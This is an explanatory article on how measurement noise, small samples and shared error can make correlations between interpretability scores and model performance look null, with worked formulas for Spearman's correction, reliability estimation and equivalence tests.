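# Reading weak correlations between interpretability scores and model performance when the scores are noisy

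## What a null correlation can mean when the scores are noisy

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs and how well people can follow an explanation of what it does. Much of the field's evidence consists of scores. For example, researchers ask volunteers to guess which images make one part of a neural network respond, have a language model grade a written description of that part, or delete the words an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. An *interpretability score* is any number meant to measure how well people can understand a model, a part of it or an explanation of it, or how far they can trust the explanation.

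Performance scores, such as accuracy in classifying images, measure how well the model does its job. If better-performing models were harder to understand, a hospital choosing a diagnostic system would have to trade performance against interpretability. If they were easier to understand, developers could improve interpretability just by improving performance. Researchers usually test whether the two kinds of score are related by computing a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 (one score falls steadily as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together). Several studies have found a *null correlation*, meaning one that is near zero or that the data cannot distinguish from zero.

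Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understand the internal features of six vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network. They wrote that "interpretability does not correlate with downstream task performance on any benchmark we examine". A result like this has at least six possible explanations, and several can hold at once:

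- Interpretability and performance are unrelated.
- One or both scores contain so much measurement noise that a real relation shows up only faintly.
- The study compared too few models to tell a moderate correlation from zero.
- Performance hardly varied among the models, which left little for interpretability to vary with.
- Some error affected both scores at once and masked a real relation.
- The score measures something other than interpretability.

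Only the first would justify telling the hospital that performance and interpretability are unrelated. Noise is especially worth suspecting here because interpretability scores can depend heavily on how researchers produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, attributes most of the variance in automated explanation scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

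Psychologists met this problem when they began to correlate test results. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* credits Charles Spearman with the solution. In *The proof and measurement of association between two things* (1904), Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for measurement error and how to obtain the reliability measure the correction requires.

The classical model treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. Let X be the observed interpretability score of a model and Y its observed performance:

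X = T + E

Y = U + F

T and U are the true scores, and E and F are the errors. "True" here means only that T is the average you would get by measuring the same thing over and over, so what counts as error depends on what you repeat. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applies the same model to numbers computed from trained networks. It calls each repetition a replicate, for example one training run with its own random starting point (its seed), and the true score is the average over all such replicates.

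*Reliability* is the share of a score's variance across the things measured that comes from real differences between them:

reliability of X = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A reliability of 1 means no noise. At 0.4, real differences account for 40% of the variance in the scores and noise for the other 60%.

To see what noise does to a correlation, suppose that the errors average to zero and are independent of each other and of both true scores. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of two variances. The covariance comes first:

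Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U) + Cov(T, F) + Cov(E, U) + Cov(E, F) = Cov(T, U)

The last three terms are zero by assumption, so noise leaves the covariance alone. It does enlarge the variances, since Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E) and Var(Y) = Var(U) + Var(F). The observed correlation thus has the right numerator over too large a denominator:

observed r = Cov(T, U) / √(Var(X) × Var(Y))

Multiplying and dividing by √(Var(T) × Var(U)) separates the true correlation from the effect of the noise:

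observed r = [Cov(T, U) / √(Var(T) × Var(U))] × √(Var(T)/Var(X) × Var(U)/Var(Y))

The bracket is the correlation between the true scores, and the two ratios under the last root are the reliabilities. This gives Spearman's result:

**observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)**

Statisticians call this shrinking toward zero *attenuation*. It can change the conclusion of a line of research. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast, used Spearman's correction to argue that a cell's messenger RNA levels largely determine its protein levels, and that noisy measurements make the relation look weaker than it is.

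Suppose the true correlation between interpretability and performance is 0.5. Benchmark accuracy is often fairly repeatable, so we assume it has a reliability of 0.9, while the interpretability score has a reliability of 0.4. The expected observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30. Measurement noise alone has made a relation that most researchers would call substantial look modest, and comparing a limited number of models adds further uncertainty.

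### How much a limited sample can tell

With an unlimited number of models, the correlation would be 0.30. A study of 20 models will find a value somewhere around that, depending on which models it includes. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If we repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying correlation.

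The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation r uses a transformation that R. A. Fisher published in 1915, z = artanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). If the N data points are independent and both scores roughly follow a bell curve, z is approximately normal with standard error 1/√(N − 3). The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below z to 1.96 above it, with both ends converted back to correlations using tanh. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) builds on the same approximation.

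With r = 0.30 and 20 models, z is 0.310 and the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243. The interval for z runs from −0.166 to 0.785, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.16 to 0.66. So the data are consistent with a weak negative correlation, no correlation, or a positive correlation stronger than the true 0.5. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of models.

| Models compared | 95% interval around an observed r of 0.30 |
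|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 to 0.89 |
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

In the last row, with 1,000 models, the interval is narrow and excludes 0.5, the correlation between the true scores. More data made the estimate of the shrunken correlation more precise but did not remove the shrinkage. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* says that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between observed and true correlation.

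### When "not significant" means "near zero"

Many papers summarize the uncertainty with a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the underlying correlation were zero. By convention, a result with a p-value above 0.05 is called "not significant". In the example with 20 models, about three studies in four would get such a result, even though the true correlation is 0.5. With six models, an observed correlation is significant only if it is above about 0.81 or below about -0.81.

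Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned medical researchers against reading non-significant results as proof that a treatment does nothing. They considered this mistake a far greater problem than significant results that have no clinical importance. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers still wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the correlation is zero, so a high p-value cannot be evidence for that assumption. It shows only that the data would be unsurprising if the correlation were zero.

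Claiming a correlation of exactly zero has a further problem. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that some effect nearly always exists in a population, so researchers need to find out its direction and size. On that view, the useful claim about interpretability and performance is that their correlation is too small to matter, and researchers have to decide beforehand how small that is.

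An equivalence test can check such a claim. Halsey illustrates it with invented heart rates for walking and rutting red deer, where a difference below 10 beats a minute has no biological meaning. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which alone can't show whether there is a meaningful difference. Halsey then runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference above +10 and the other against a difference below −10. They give p = 0.003 and p = 0.01, so we can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. In a second scenario, the tests give p = 0.003 and p = 0.437, so a meaningful difference is still possible and more data are needed to tell.

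For a correlation, the equivalent check is whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the chosen margin. (The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.) Suppose researchers decide that correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 are negligible. If they compare 20 models and observe a correlation of exactly zero, the 90% interval runs from −0.38 to 0.38, so they have not shown that the correlation is negligible. To show that, they would need 69 models, even with an observed correlation of exactly zero. This calculation covers only the correlation between the observed scores. With the earlier reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.12, so ruling it out would take about 190 models.

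Bayes factors can also measure the evidence for a correlation of zero. They compare how well the data fit zero with how well they fit a range of other values that seemed plausible beforehand. Halsey cites a common guideline that a factor of 3 in favor of zero is moderate evidence and 10 is strong, while values close to 1 are inconclusive. As with an equivalence test, though, strong evidence for zero applies only to the observed scores unless the statistical model includes the measurement noise.

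### A firm null from a noisy score

The difference between observed and true correlations matters most in large studies, where a null result looks most convincing. Many of these studies concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that represent a model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A single SAE can supply thousands of features to score.

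Suppose a team scores 1,000 features for interpretability, correlates the scores with some measure of how useful each feature is, and finds r = 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11. This is a firm null by the standards of the previous section, and it passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. Now suppose the interpretability score has a reliability of 0.05 and the usefulness measure has one of 0.8. The square root of their product is 0.2, so the observed correlation is a fifth of the true one. Dividing by 0.2 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.25, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with both no relation and a strong one.

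Scoring another 100,000 features would narrow that range. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.05 and the team knew both reliabilities exactly, the interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.22 to 0.28, which rules out zero. The observed correlation would still be only a fifth of the true one, so a reader who saw it uncorrected would still take it for a null. Measuring each feature more often, or more carefully, would bring the observed value closer to the true one. A study with precise scores can have the opposite problem if it covers too few models. With noise-free scores for only six models, an observed correlation of 0.05 would have an interval from −0.79 to 0.83, and repeating the measurements would not narrow it.

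*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) describes an experiment that shows the effects of both measurement noise and a small sample size. The experiment used five samples of fish extract, each measured ten times by nuclear magnetic resonance, to correlate the strength of two signals. With one randomly chosen measurement per sample, the correlation could be anywhere between −1 and 1. Averaging several measurements of each sample narrowed the spread considerably, but much of it remained because there were still only five samples.

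Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, as in the example with 1,000 features, is called *disattenuation*. It requires an estimate of each reliability. Researchers usually get one by measuring the same things repeatedly and computing an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which compares how much the things differ from each other with how much repeated measurements of the same thing differ. The upper limit of 0.56 assumes the reliabilities are known, but in practice they are uncertain too, and a small error in a low reliability can change the corrected correlation a lot. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports a simulation of noisy psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

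### What each data point is

The N in Fisher's formula is the number of points in the scatter plot. Each point represents one *unit of analysis*, which can be a feature, a training run, a model or a dataset. Colin and colleagues analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people, but for the correlation with performance they averaged these into scores for six models, so N is 6. An observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.81 over six points, compared with about ±0.02 over 13,400 independent points. The thousands of responses reduce the noise in each model's score, but they don't increase the number of models.

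The unit also determines what a correlation is about. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses trained SAEs as its data points, with 30 SAEs for each of three settings, where a setting is one layer of one language model. It relates the SAEs' interpretability to how well they work for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adjusting its internal features. Such a correlation can help someone choose between SAEs for the same language model, but it cannot show whether more capable language models are easier to understand, because the language model stays the same within each setting. Correlations can even have opposite signs at different levels. Within every model, the more useful features might be easier to understand, while models whose features are more useful overall are harder to understand.

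The reliability of a score depends on whether it is used to compare features or models. A score may be close to useless for telling features apart and still give a reliable average for a model, because much of the noise cancels over hundreds of features. Anyone correcting a correlation across models for noise therefore needs the reliability of the model averages. Using the reliability of single-feature scores would make the correction far too large.

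A correlation can also be weak because the units are too alike. *Range restriction* is the weakening of a correlation when one of the variables hardly varies in the sample, as when a study compares ten image classifiers that all score between 90% and 91%. The narrow range also lowers reliability, because the noise stays the same while the real differences shrink. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. If the standard deviation of the true scores is halved, their variance falls to 1 and reliability falls to 0.5. A reliability estimated from a varied set of models can therefore be much too high for a set of similar models.

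### Errors that both scores share

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. That is doubtful when both scores come from the same training run or the same test images. If one model happens to be tested on unusually hard images, its accuracy and interpretability score may both fall. This *shared error* can raise, hide or reverse a correlation.

Saccenti and colleagues worked out how. In the simplest case, both scores have the same amount of real variance, which one can set to 1. Write u for the variance of the independent error in each score and s for the variance of an error that pushes both scores in the same direction. Then

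observed r = (true r + s) / (1 + u + s)

When s = 0, this is ordinary attenuation. Suppose instead that the true correlation is −0.3, so better models are harder to understand, and that u is 0.2. If s is 0.3, the numerator is zero, and so is the observed correlation. If s is 0.5, the observed correlation is +0.12, which has the wrong sign. With the same u and s, a true correlation of zero would appear as a spurious correlation of 0.29. An error that pushes the two scores in opposite directions enters the numerator with a minus sign, so it can hide a positive correlation.

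Disattenuation cannot correct a zero correlation caused by correlated errors, because zero divided by any reliability is still zero. A larger sample doesn't help either, since the estimate converges on the wrong value. Researchers have to address the problem in how they collect the data. Li and Ni examined two measures of how difficult a training image is for a network and found that their errors had a correlation of +0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they took the two scores from different runs before correlating them.

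### Whether the score measures interpretability

A score can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Colin and colleagues checked it for an older test, in which people see images that strongly activate a part of a network and images that barely activate it, then pick which of two new images will activate it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the part responds to. People should then have scored 50%, the rate for guessing. They scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently because they could still use the barely activating images to rule out the wrong answer. The older test therefore partly measures skill at elimination, by an amount that differs between networks. The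 same effect would recur each time the test was repeated, so high reliability doesn't rule it out.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they expected a feature to respond in a new image and, in separate tasks, to describe the feature in words. Across the six models, the clicking and description scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.84, depending on how the researchers scored the descriptions. That is encouraging, but with six models the interval around 0.84 runs from 0.09 to 0.98. Both kinds of task also used the same images to explain each feature, so a flaw in those images could have pushed both scores in the same direction.

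## Estimating reliability and correcting a correlation

The examples so far took the reliabilities as given. Researchers can estimate them by repeating the measurements, or by splitting one measurement into halves and checking how closely the halves agree. Correcting a correlation by dividing by such an estimate can leave it further from the true value than it was before.

### Repeated runs

Suppose a team scores three models for interpretability and then repeats the whole procedure with new volunteers. Model A gets 52 and 58, model B gets 63 and 57, and model C gets 62 and 68. The two runs differ by six points for every model, while the models' averages are 55, 60 and 65. The ICC compares these two kinds of difference. For N units measured K times each, it uses two quantities:

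MSB = K × Σ(unit average − overall average)² / (N − 1)

MSW = Σ(single score − unit average)² / (N × (K − 1))

MSB, the mean square between units, reflects how much the models' averages differ. MSW, the mean square within units, reflects how much runs of the same model differ. Here MSB is 2 × (25 + 0 + 25) / 2 = 50 and MSW is 54 / 3 = 18. If the models were identical, noise alone would still make their averages differ, and MSB would then be about as large as MSW. Only the excess of MSB over MSW is evidence of real differences:

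reliability of a single run = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

reliability of the average of K runs = 1 − MSW / MSB

In the example, the estimated reliability is 0.47 for a single run and 0.64 for the average of two runs. A correction has to use the reliability of the scores that were correlated. If the scatter plot shows two-run averages, using the single-run reliability overcorrects.

When MSW exceeds MSB, the estimate is negative, although a true reliability can't be. This happens by chance when real differences are small or units are few. The estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of units. Li and Ni calculated that, for 1,000 units with a true reliability of 0.5, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.024 with two runs per unit and 0.012 with twenty.

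Comparisons across models usually have far fewer than 1,000 units. With six models and four runs each, an estimated reliability of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.96, assuming normally distributed scores and noise. More runs per model would narrow that interval only partly, because six models are too few to estimate precisely how much models in general differ.

### Averages and split halves

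Averaging K runs leaves the real differences alone and divides the noise variance by K. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the resulting reliability:

**reliability of K runs = K × r₁ / (1 + (K − 1) × r₁)**

where r₁ is the reliability of one run. A score with a reliability of 0.4 reaches 1.6 / 2.2 = 0.73 when researchers average four runs. In the earlier example, where the true correlation was 0.5 and the performance score had a reliability of 0.9, this would raise the expected observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.40. Getting the interpretability score to 0.9 as well would take 14 runs.

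Many scores come from a single run but average over many images, documents or volunteers. Researchers can then divide that material into two random halves, compute each unit's score on each half, and correlate the halves across units. This correlation, r, is the reliability of a half-length measurement. Setting K to 2 in the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full-length measurement, 2r / (1 + r). A single random split can give an estimate that is too high or too low by chance, so it is better to average over many splits. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the version common in neuroscience, which averages the Spearman–Brown values over the splits, replaces a negative average with zero and takes the square root.

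That square root is the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that a noise-free score can be expected to have with the noisy one. It is higher than the reliability itself, so a noise-free score can correlate with a noisy one more strongly than a second noisy measurement does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one language model's predictions about ideology correlated at 0.47 with the answers of a random half of the respondents, while the other half's answers correlated with them at only 0.35. The predictions contain no sampling noise, so their ceiling was √0.35, or 0.59.

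Some ceilings are very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' ratings with people's ratings averaged by occupation. The two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.049, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.093. The ceiling is therefore about 0.30, the correlation with the human ratings that even a perfect judge would be expected to reach. This ceiling is uncertain, because the interval around the split-half correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40.

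Skipping the Spearman–Brown step also leads to overcorrection. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. For each head, they measured how closely its output aligned with a vector the head computes from the current word, and how much the model's prediction error changed when they removed the aligned part of the output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the two measures correlated at 0.149 across 144 heads. The removal effect had a split-half reliability of 0.419, and correcting the correlation with the half-length reliabilities gave 0.231. But the 0.149 was computed from both halves together, so the correction should use full-length reliabilities, which give 0.19. Basavaraj and Kumar call their figure a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate.

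Whether to apply the Spearman–Brown step can make a larger difference than that. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a score for how well one language model can reconstruct another's instructions from examples, and correlated it with the accuracy of the labels those instructions produce. For creative writing, the corrected correlation was 0.61 with the step and 0.78 without it. They also report that different rows of their results had used different conventions. A corrected correlation is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the raw correlation and both reliabilities, as theirs does.

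### Which variation counts as noise

A split-half reliability estimate accounts only for noise in whatever the researchers split. If they split the test images, the estimate accounts for chance in the choice of images but not for variation between training runs. A score can therefore have high split-half reliability and still change a lot when the model is retrained.

Li and Ni propose deciding what counts as noise before looking at the data. A source of variation is a *replicate* if the reported result doesn't specify its setting and any setting could stand in for another. Researchers should average over replicates. If the result does specify the setting, the source is a *protocol*, and changing the setting changes the question being studied. "Accuracy on this benchmark" doesn't specify the order of the answer options, so option order is a replicate. "Two-shot accuracy" specifies that the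 prompt contained two solved examples, so the number of examples is a protocol.

Averaging over protocols can hide real disagreement. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the language model Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. On average, Qwen2-1.5B leads by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and comparing averages gave a single winner in 15 of them. When in doubt, they treat a setting as a protocol, because separating two settings that agree loses only some statistical power.

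The same rule applies to interpretability scores. If a paper claims that certain features are easy to understand, without saying for whom, then each person or language model grading the explanations is a replicate, and disagreement between graders is noise. If the claim is only about how one particular grader rates the features, that grader is fixed, and disagreement with other graders doesn't count as noise. The score will usually be less reliable for the first claim, which is broader.

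If every grader scores every feature, a lenient grader raises all the features' scores equally, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The simple ICC above still counts this leniency as noise, so it underestimates the reliability relevant to the correlation. A two-way ICC first removes differences in leniency between graders. If different graders score different features, however, leniency changes the features' ranking and should count as noise.

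Repeated measurements also have to measure the same thing. Li and Ni trained an image classifier three times and correlated each dimension of its internal representation across runs. The average reliability was 0.003, but dimension 12 of one run need not correspond to dimension 12 of another. After they rotated the representations to match, using half of the test images, the reliability on the other half was 0.813. Anyone who retrains a network to test the reliability of feature scores also has to match the features before comparing their scores.

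### Where Spearman's correction fails

Li and Ni's main example uses the two image-difficulty scores from the previous section. EL2N is the size of the network's error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the probability of the correct answer fluctuates during training. They trained a network twice on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They then correlated the two scores within each class of about 500 images and applied Spearman's correction.

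In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, as low as −0.06, and Li and Ni had to set a minimum of one billionth for the product of the two reliabilities to make the division possible. Low reliability may not explain all 70 cases. The two scores probably have a true correlation of around 0.9, so a small overcorrection is enough to push the corrected value past 1. The scores also came from the same training runs, which can inflate the observed correlation.

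Li and Ni prove that computing the correlation from some training runs and the reliabilities from others does not fix this. Spearman's correction still has infinite mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) whenever the estimated reliabilities can fall arbitrarily close to zero, because using separate runs does not keep the denominator away from zero.

The argument looks only at cases where both estimates are positive. The squared corrected correlation is then at least the squared observed correlation divided by the estimated reliability of X. Call that estimate t, and suppose that near zero it is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same width. Values of t between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute a certain amount to the average of 1/t. Values between 0.001 and 0.01 are ten times rarer, but 1/t is ten times larger, so they contribute the same amount again.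 So does every further tenfold step toward zero. In symbols, the average is at least a constant times

∫₀^δ dt / t = ∞

where δ is any small positive number.

With many units and a reliability well above zero, reliability estimates this close to zero are too rare to matter in practice, but they are common with few units or very noisy scores. Cutting impossible correlations back to 1 or −1 makes the error finite, but it remains large because many corrected correlations then fall exactly on those limits.

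### A correction with a gate

Li and Ni's alternative corrects only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and even then it corrects cautiously:

1. Measure each unit K times with both scores. If possible, compute the observed correlation from separate runs.
2. Estimate the reliability of each score as 1 − MSW / MSB.
3. Test whether each reliability could be zero, by comparing MSB / MSW with a threshold from the F distribution at a 10% error level. With 50 units and three runs the threshold is 1.357, so an estimated reliability has to exceed about 0.26. If either score fails, report the uncorrected correlation and mark it "declined".
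4. For scores that pass, compute an upper confidence bound on each reliability, u = 1 − (1 − estimate) / q, where q is another F threshold (1.392 in the same setting).
5. Check whether the noise grows or shrinks with the score. If it does so strongly, compute a second upper bound by resampling the units and use the larger of the two.
6. If the observed correlation averages a different number of runs than the reliabilities, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
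7. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result back to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose 50 units give an observed correlation of 0.20, and both scores have an estimated reliability of 0.4 for the average of three runs. Spearman's formula gives 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.50. The upper bounds on the two reliabilities are both 0.57, so the gated method gives 0.20 / 0.57 = 0.35. In this setting, the gated method can multiply a correlation by at most 2.12.

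Li and Ni tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true correlation. The first row of the table is their basic setting, with 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for both scores. Each of the other rows changes one thing about that setting. The numbers are mean squared errors, except in the last column.

| Setting | Uncorrected | Spearman, cut back to ±1 | Gated | Declined |
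|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, true correlation 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| True correlation 0 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 87% |
| True correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 100 units | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 units | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 50 units, the gated method does no better than leaving the correlation uncorrected, because it almost never corrects it. With 500 units, it more than halves the error. The second row matters most when the true correlation is zero. Spearman's formula is then typically off by about 0.75 (the square root of 0.57), so it often makes unrelated quantities look strongly related.

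The uncorrected value can also mislead. In the basic setting the expected observed correlation is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and this shrinkage accounts for most of the error of 0.12. If a paper reported 0.08, marked "declined", that would be evidence only that its scores are too noisy for a correction, not that the relation is weak. When the true correlation is 0.8, the gated method also does worse than an alternative that chooses a minimum reliability by simulation and has an error of 0.29.

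The method does change the answer on the full set of 50,000 training images. Li and Ni took EL2N from one training run, dynamic uncertainty from a second, and the reliabilities from two others. Over eight runs, they estimated single-run reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.84. The observed correlation was 0.64 and the corrected one was 0.88. Spearman's plain formula gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how the runs were assigned, and another estimator gave 0.93. The true value for real images is unknown, but all the estimates suggest that the two scores are much more alike than the observed correlation implies.

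### What a correction adds to a null result

When the reliabilities are known, disattenuation divides the correlation and both ends of its confidence interval by the same positive number. An interval that contains zero before the correction therefore still contains it afterward, and the p-value for a correlation of zero doesn't change, so a nonsignificant correlation stays nonsignificant. The correction can still show which true correlations are possible. In the earlier example of 1,000 features, the interval from −0.01 to 0.11 became −0.06 to 0.56.

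That interval is too narrow if the reliabilities are themselves estimates. Moss's method for this case treats the observed correlation and the square roots of the two reliabilities as three estimates, each with its own sample size, and puts all three on Fisher's z scale. For each possible true correlation, it finds the combination of observed correlation and reliabilities that would produce that value and lies closest to the three estimates, measured in standard errors. If that combination is too far away, the method rejects the value. The values that remain form the confidence set.

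Moss gives an example with an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each estimated from 100 units. Spearman's formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.40. If the reliabilities were known exactly, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.02 to 0.78. Moss's interval runs from −0.16 to 0.996, which excludes little except clearly negative correlations.

The method is deliberately cautious. In Moss's simulations, the version for correlations covered the true value about 99% of the time, against a target of 95%. The interval that assumes known reliabilities covered it only 82% of the time on average, and did worst in small samples. That caution explains why Moss's interval contains zero here while the simpler one doesn't. A test of whether the true correlation is zero doesn't need to account for uncertainty about the reliabilities, because if the true correlation is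 zero, the expected observed correlation is zero whatever the reliabilities are. The ordinary test on the uncorrected scores is therefore enough. Moss's interval is more useful at the end farther from zero, which shows how strong the true correlation could be once noise is taken into account.

### Ruling out the correlations that matter

To account for the noise in an equivalence test, researchers can multiply the smallest true correlation they care about, say 0.2, by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) and use the result as the margin for the observed correlation.

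Suppose 1,000 features give an observed correlation of 0.02, with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.07. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.13. The whole interval lies between −0.13 and 0.13, so the team can conclude that the true correlation is weaker than 0.2 in either direction. If the reliabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.06, which is inside the interval, so the team can't rule it out.

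The number of units needed grows quickly as reliability falls. The table covers the case where the performance score has a reliability of 0.9, the smallest correlation of interest is 0.2, and the observed correlation is exactly zero, which is the most favorable result.

| Reliability of the interpretability score | Units needed to rule out a true correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 95 |
| 0.4 | about 190 |
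| 0.2 | about 380 |
| 0.1 | about 750 |
| 0.05 | about 1,500 |

Studies that compare features can reach these numbers, but studies that compare models usually can't. With 20 models and an interpretability score of reliability 0.4, an observed correlation of zero is still compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.63.

If the reliabilities are uncertain, an equivalence test should use low estimates of them. Overestimating reliability makes the margin too wide, so it becomes too easy to conclude that no relevant correlation exists. Li and Ni's method uses upper bounds instead, to avoid exaggerating a correlation.

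One of Basavaraj and Kumar's results is a well-supported null. In the language model Pythia-410M, the structural score and the effect of removal had a correlation of −0.025 across 384 heads. The full-length reliabilities were about 0.69 for the effect and nearly 1 for the structural score. After correction, the 90% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.07, which excludes even a fairly weak relation. In GPT-2, another small language model, the corrected correlation is about 0.49. The calculation treats the heads as independent, though heads in the same model may not be, and its formulas are only approximate for rank correlations such as these. Still, noise alone does not plausibly explain such a large gap between the two models.

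Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, reasoned in the other direction, from a possible true correlation to what they should have seen. They put long passages of pseudo-words before benchmark questions and recorded how each question's accuracy changed for eight language models, to see whether the same questions were affected in different models. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average correlation between models was 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.02.

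Each question had only 20 answers with the pseudo-words and 20 without, so noise could easily have hidden a correlation. The split-half reliabilities on MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 and were at least 0.75 after the Spearman–Brown correction. A true correlation of 0.30 would therefore have appeared as at least 0.22. A correlation of that size would have been easy to detect with 500 questions, so the null result is convincing for this benchmark.

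The argument is weaker for some of the other comparisons. On GPQA, a set of 190 difficult science questions, two of the models had split-half reliabilities of only 0.22 and 0.32. For that pair, a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as about 0.13, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 190 questions.

### Adding shared error to the formula

When the errors in the two scores are correlated, the term Cov(E, F) in the covariance no longer vanishes. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two scores adds a second part to Spearman's formula:

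**observed r = true r × √(R_X × R_Y) + error correlation × √((1 − R_X) × (1 − R_Y))**

R_X and R_Y are the two reliabilities, and the error correlation is the correlation between E and F. Saccenti and colleagues' formula in the previous section is a special case, written in terms of variances.

A moderate error correlation can completely hide a strong relation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, both reliabilities are 0.5 and the error correlation is −0.5. The true correlation contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the observed correlation, and the error correlation contributes −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the observed correlation is zero.

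The errors in two scores can easily become negatively correlated when both scores use the same noisy number with opposite signs. Li and Ni simulated points that tended to keep moving in the same direction, and observed their positions with some noise. If a point appears too far ahead at one moment, the step before looks too long and the step after looks too short. The measured correlation between successive steps was therefore negative even where the movement was persistent. This estimate had an average error of 0.44, which dividing by a reliability could not remove. When they took the two steps from separate observations of the same movement and corrected for noise, the error fell to 0.0007.

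An interpretability score can also share measurement error with the performance score. Suppose a team measures how faithful an explanation is by deleting the words it marks as important and subtracting the resulting accuracy from the original accuracy. If the team also uses the original accuracy as its performance score, a lucky set of test questions raises both scores, so their errors are positively correlated. If the team instead reverses the sign of the faithfulness score, so that a smaller drop in accuracy scores higher, the errors are negatively correlated.

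When errors are correlated, disattenuation makes matters worse, because it divides the second part of the formula by the reliabilities as well. The corrected correlation is then off by

error correlation × √((1 − R_X) × (1 − R_Y) / (R_X × R_Y))

When both reliabilities are 0.2, an error correlation of 0.1 shifts the corrected value by 0.4. In Li and Ni's simulations, which used two-run averages with a reliability of 0.67, error correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 added 0.15 and 0.29, close to the 0.15 and 0.30 the formula predicts. Shared error has little effect if one score is almost free of noise. In Basavaraj and Kumar's data for Pythia-160M, the structural score was so reliable that shared error could have moved the observed correlation by at most about 0.04.

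Taking the two scores from different data, as Li and Ni did with their training runs, can change a correlation a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy most on the questions where its uncertainty is highest. When they measured uncertainty and change on the same answers, the correlation was 0.66, which was too high because the two scores shared error. On separate answers it fell to 0.21, which was too low because the scores were noisy. With that much noise, even a perfect relation would have appeared as only about 0.43, so dividing 0.21 by 0.43 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.49.

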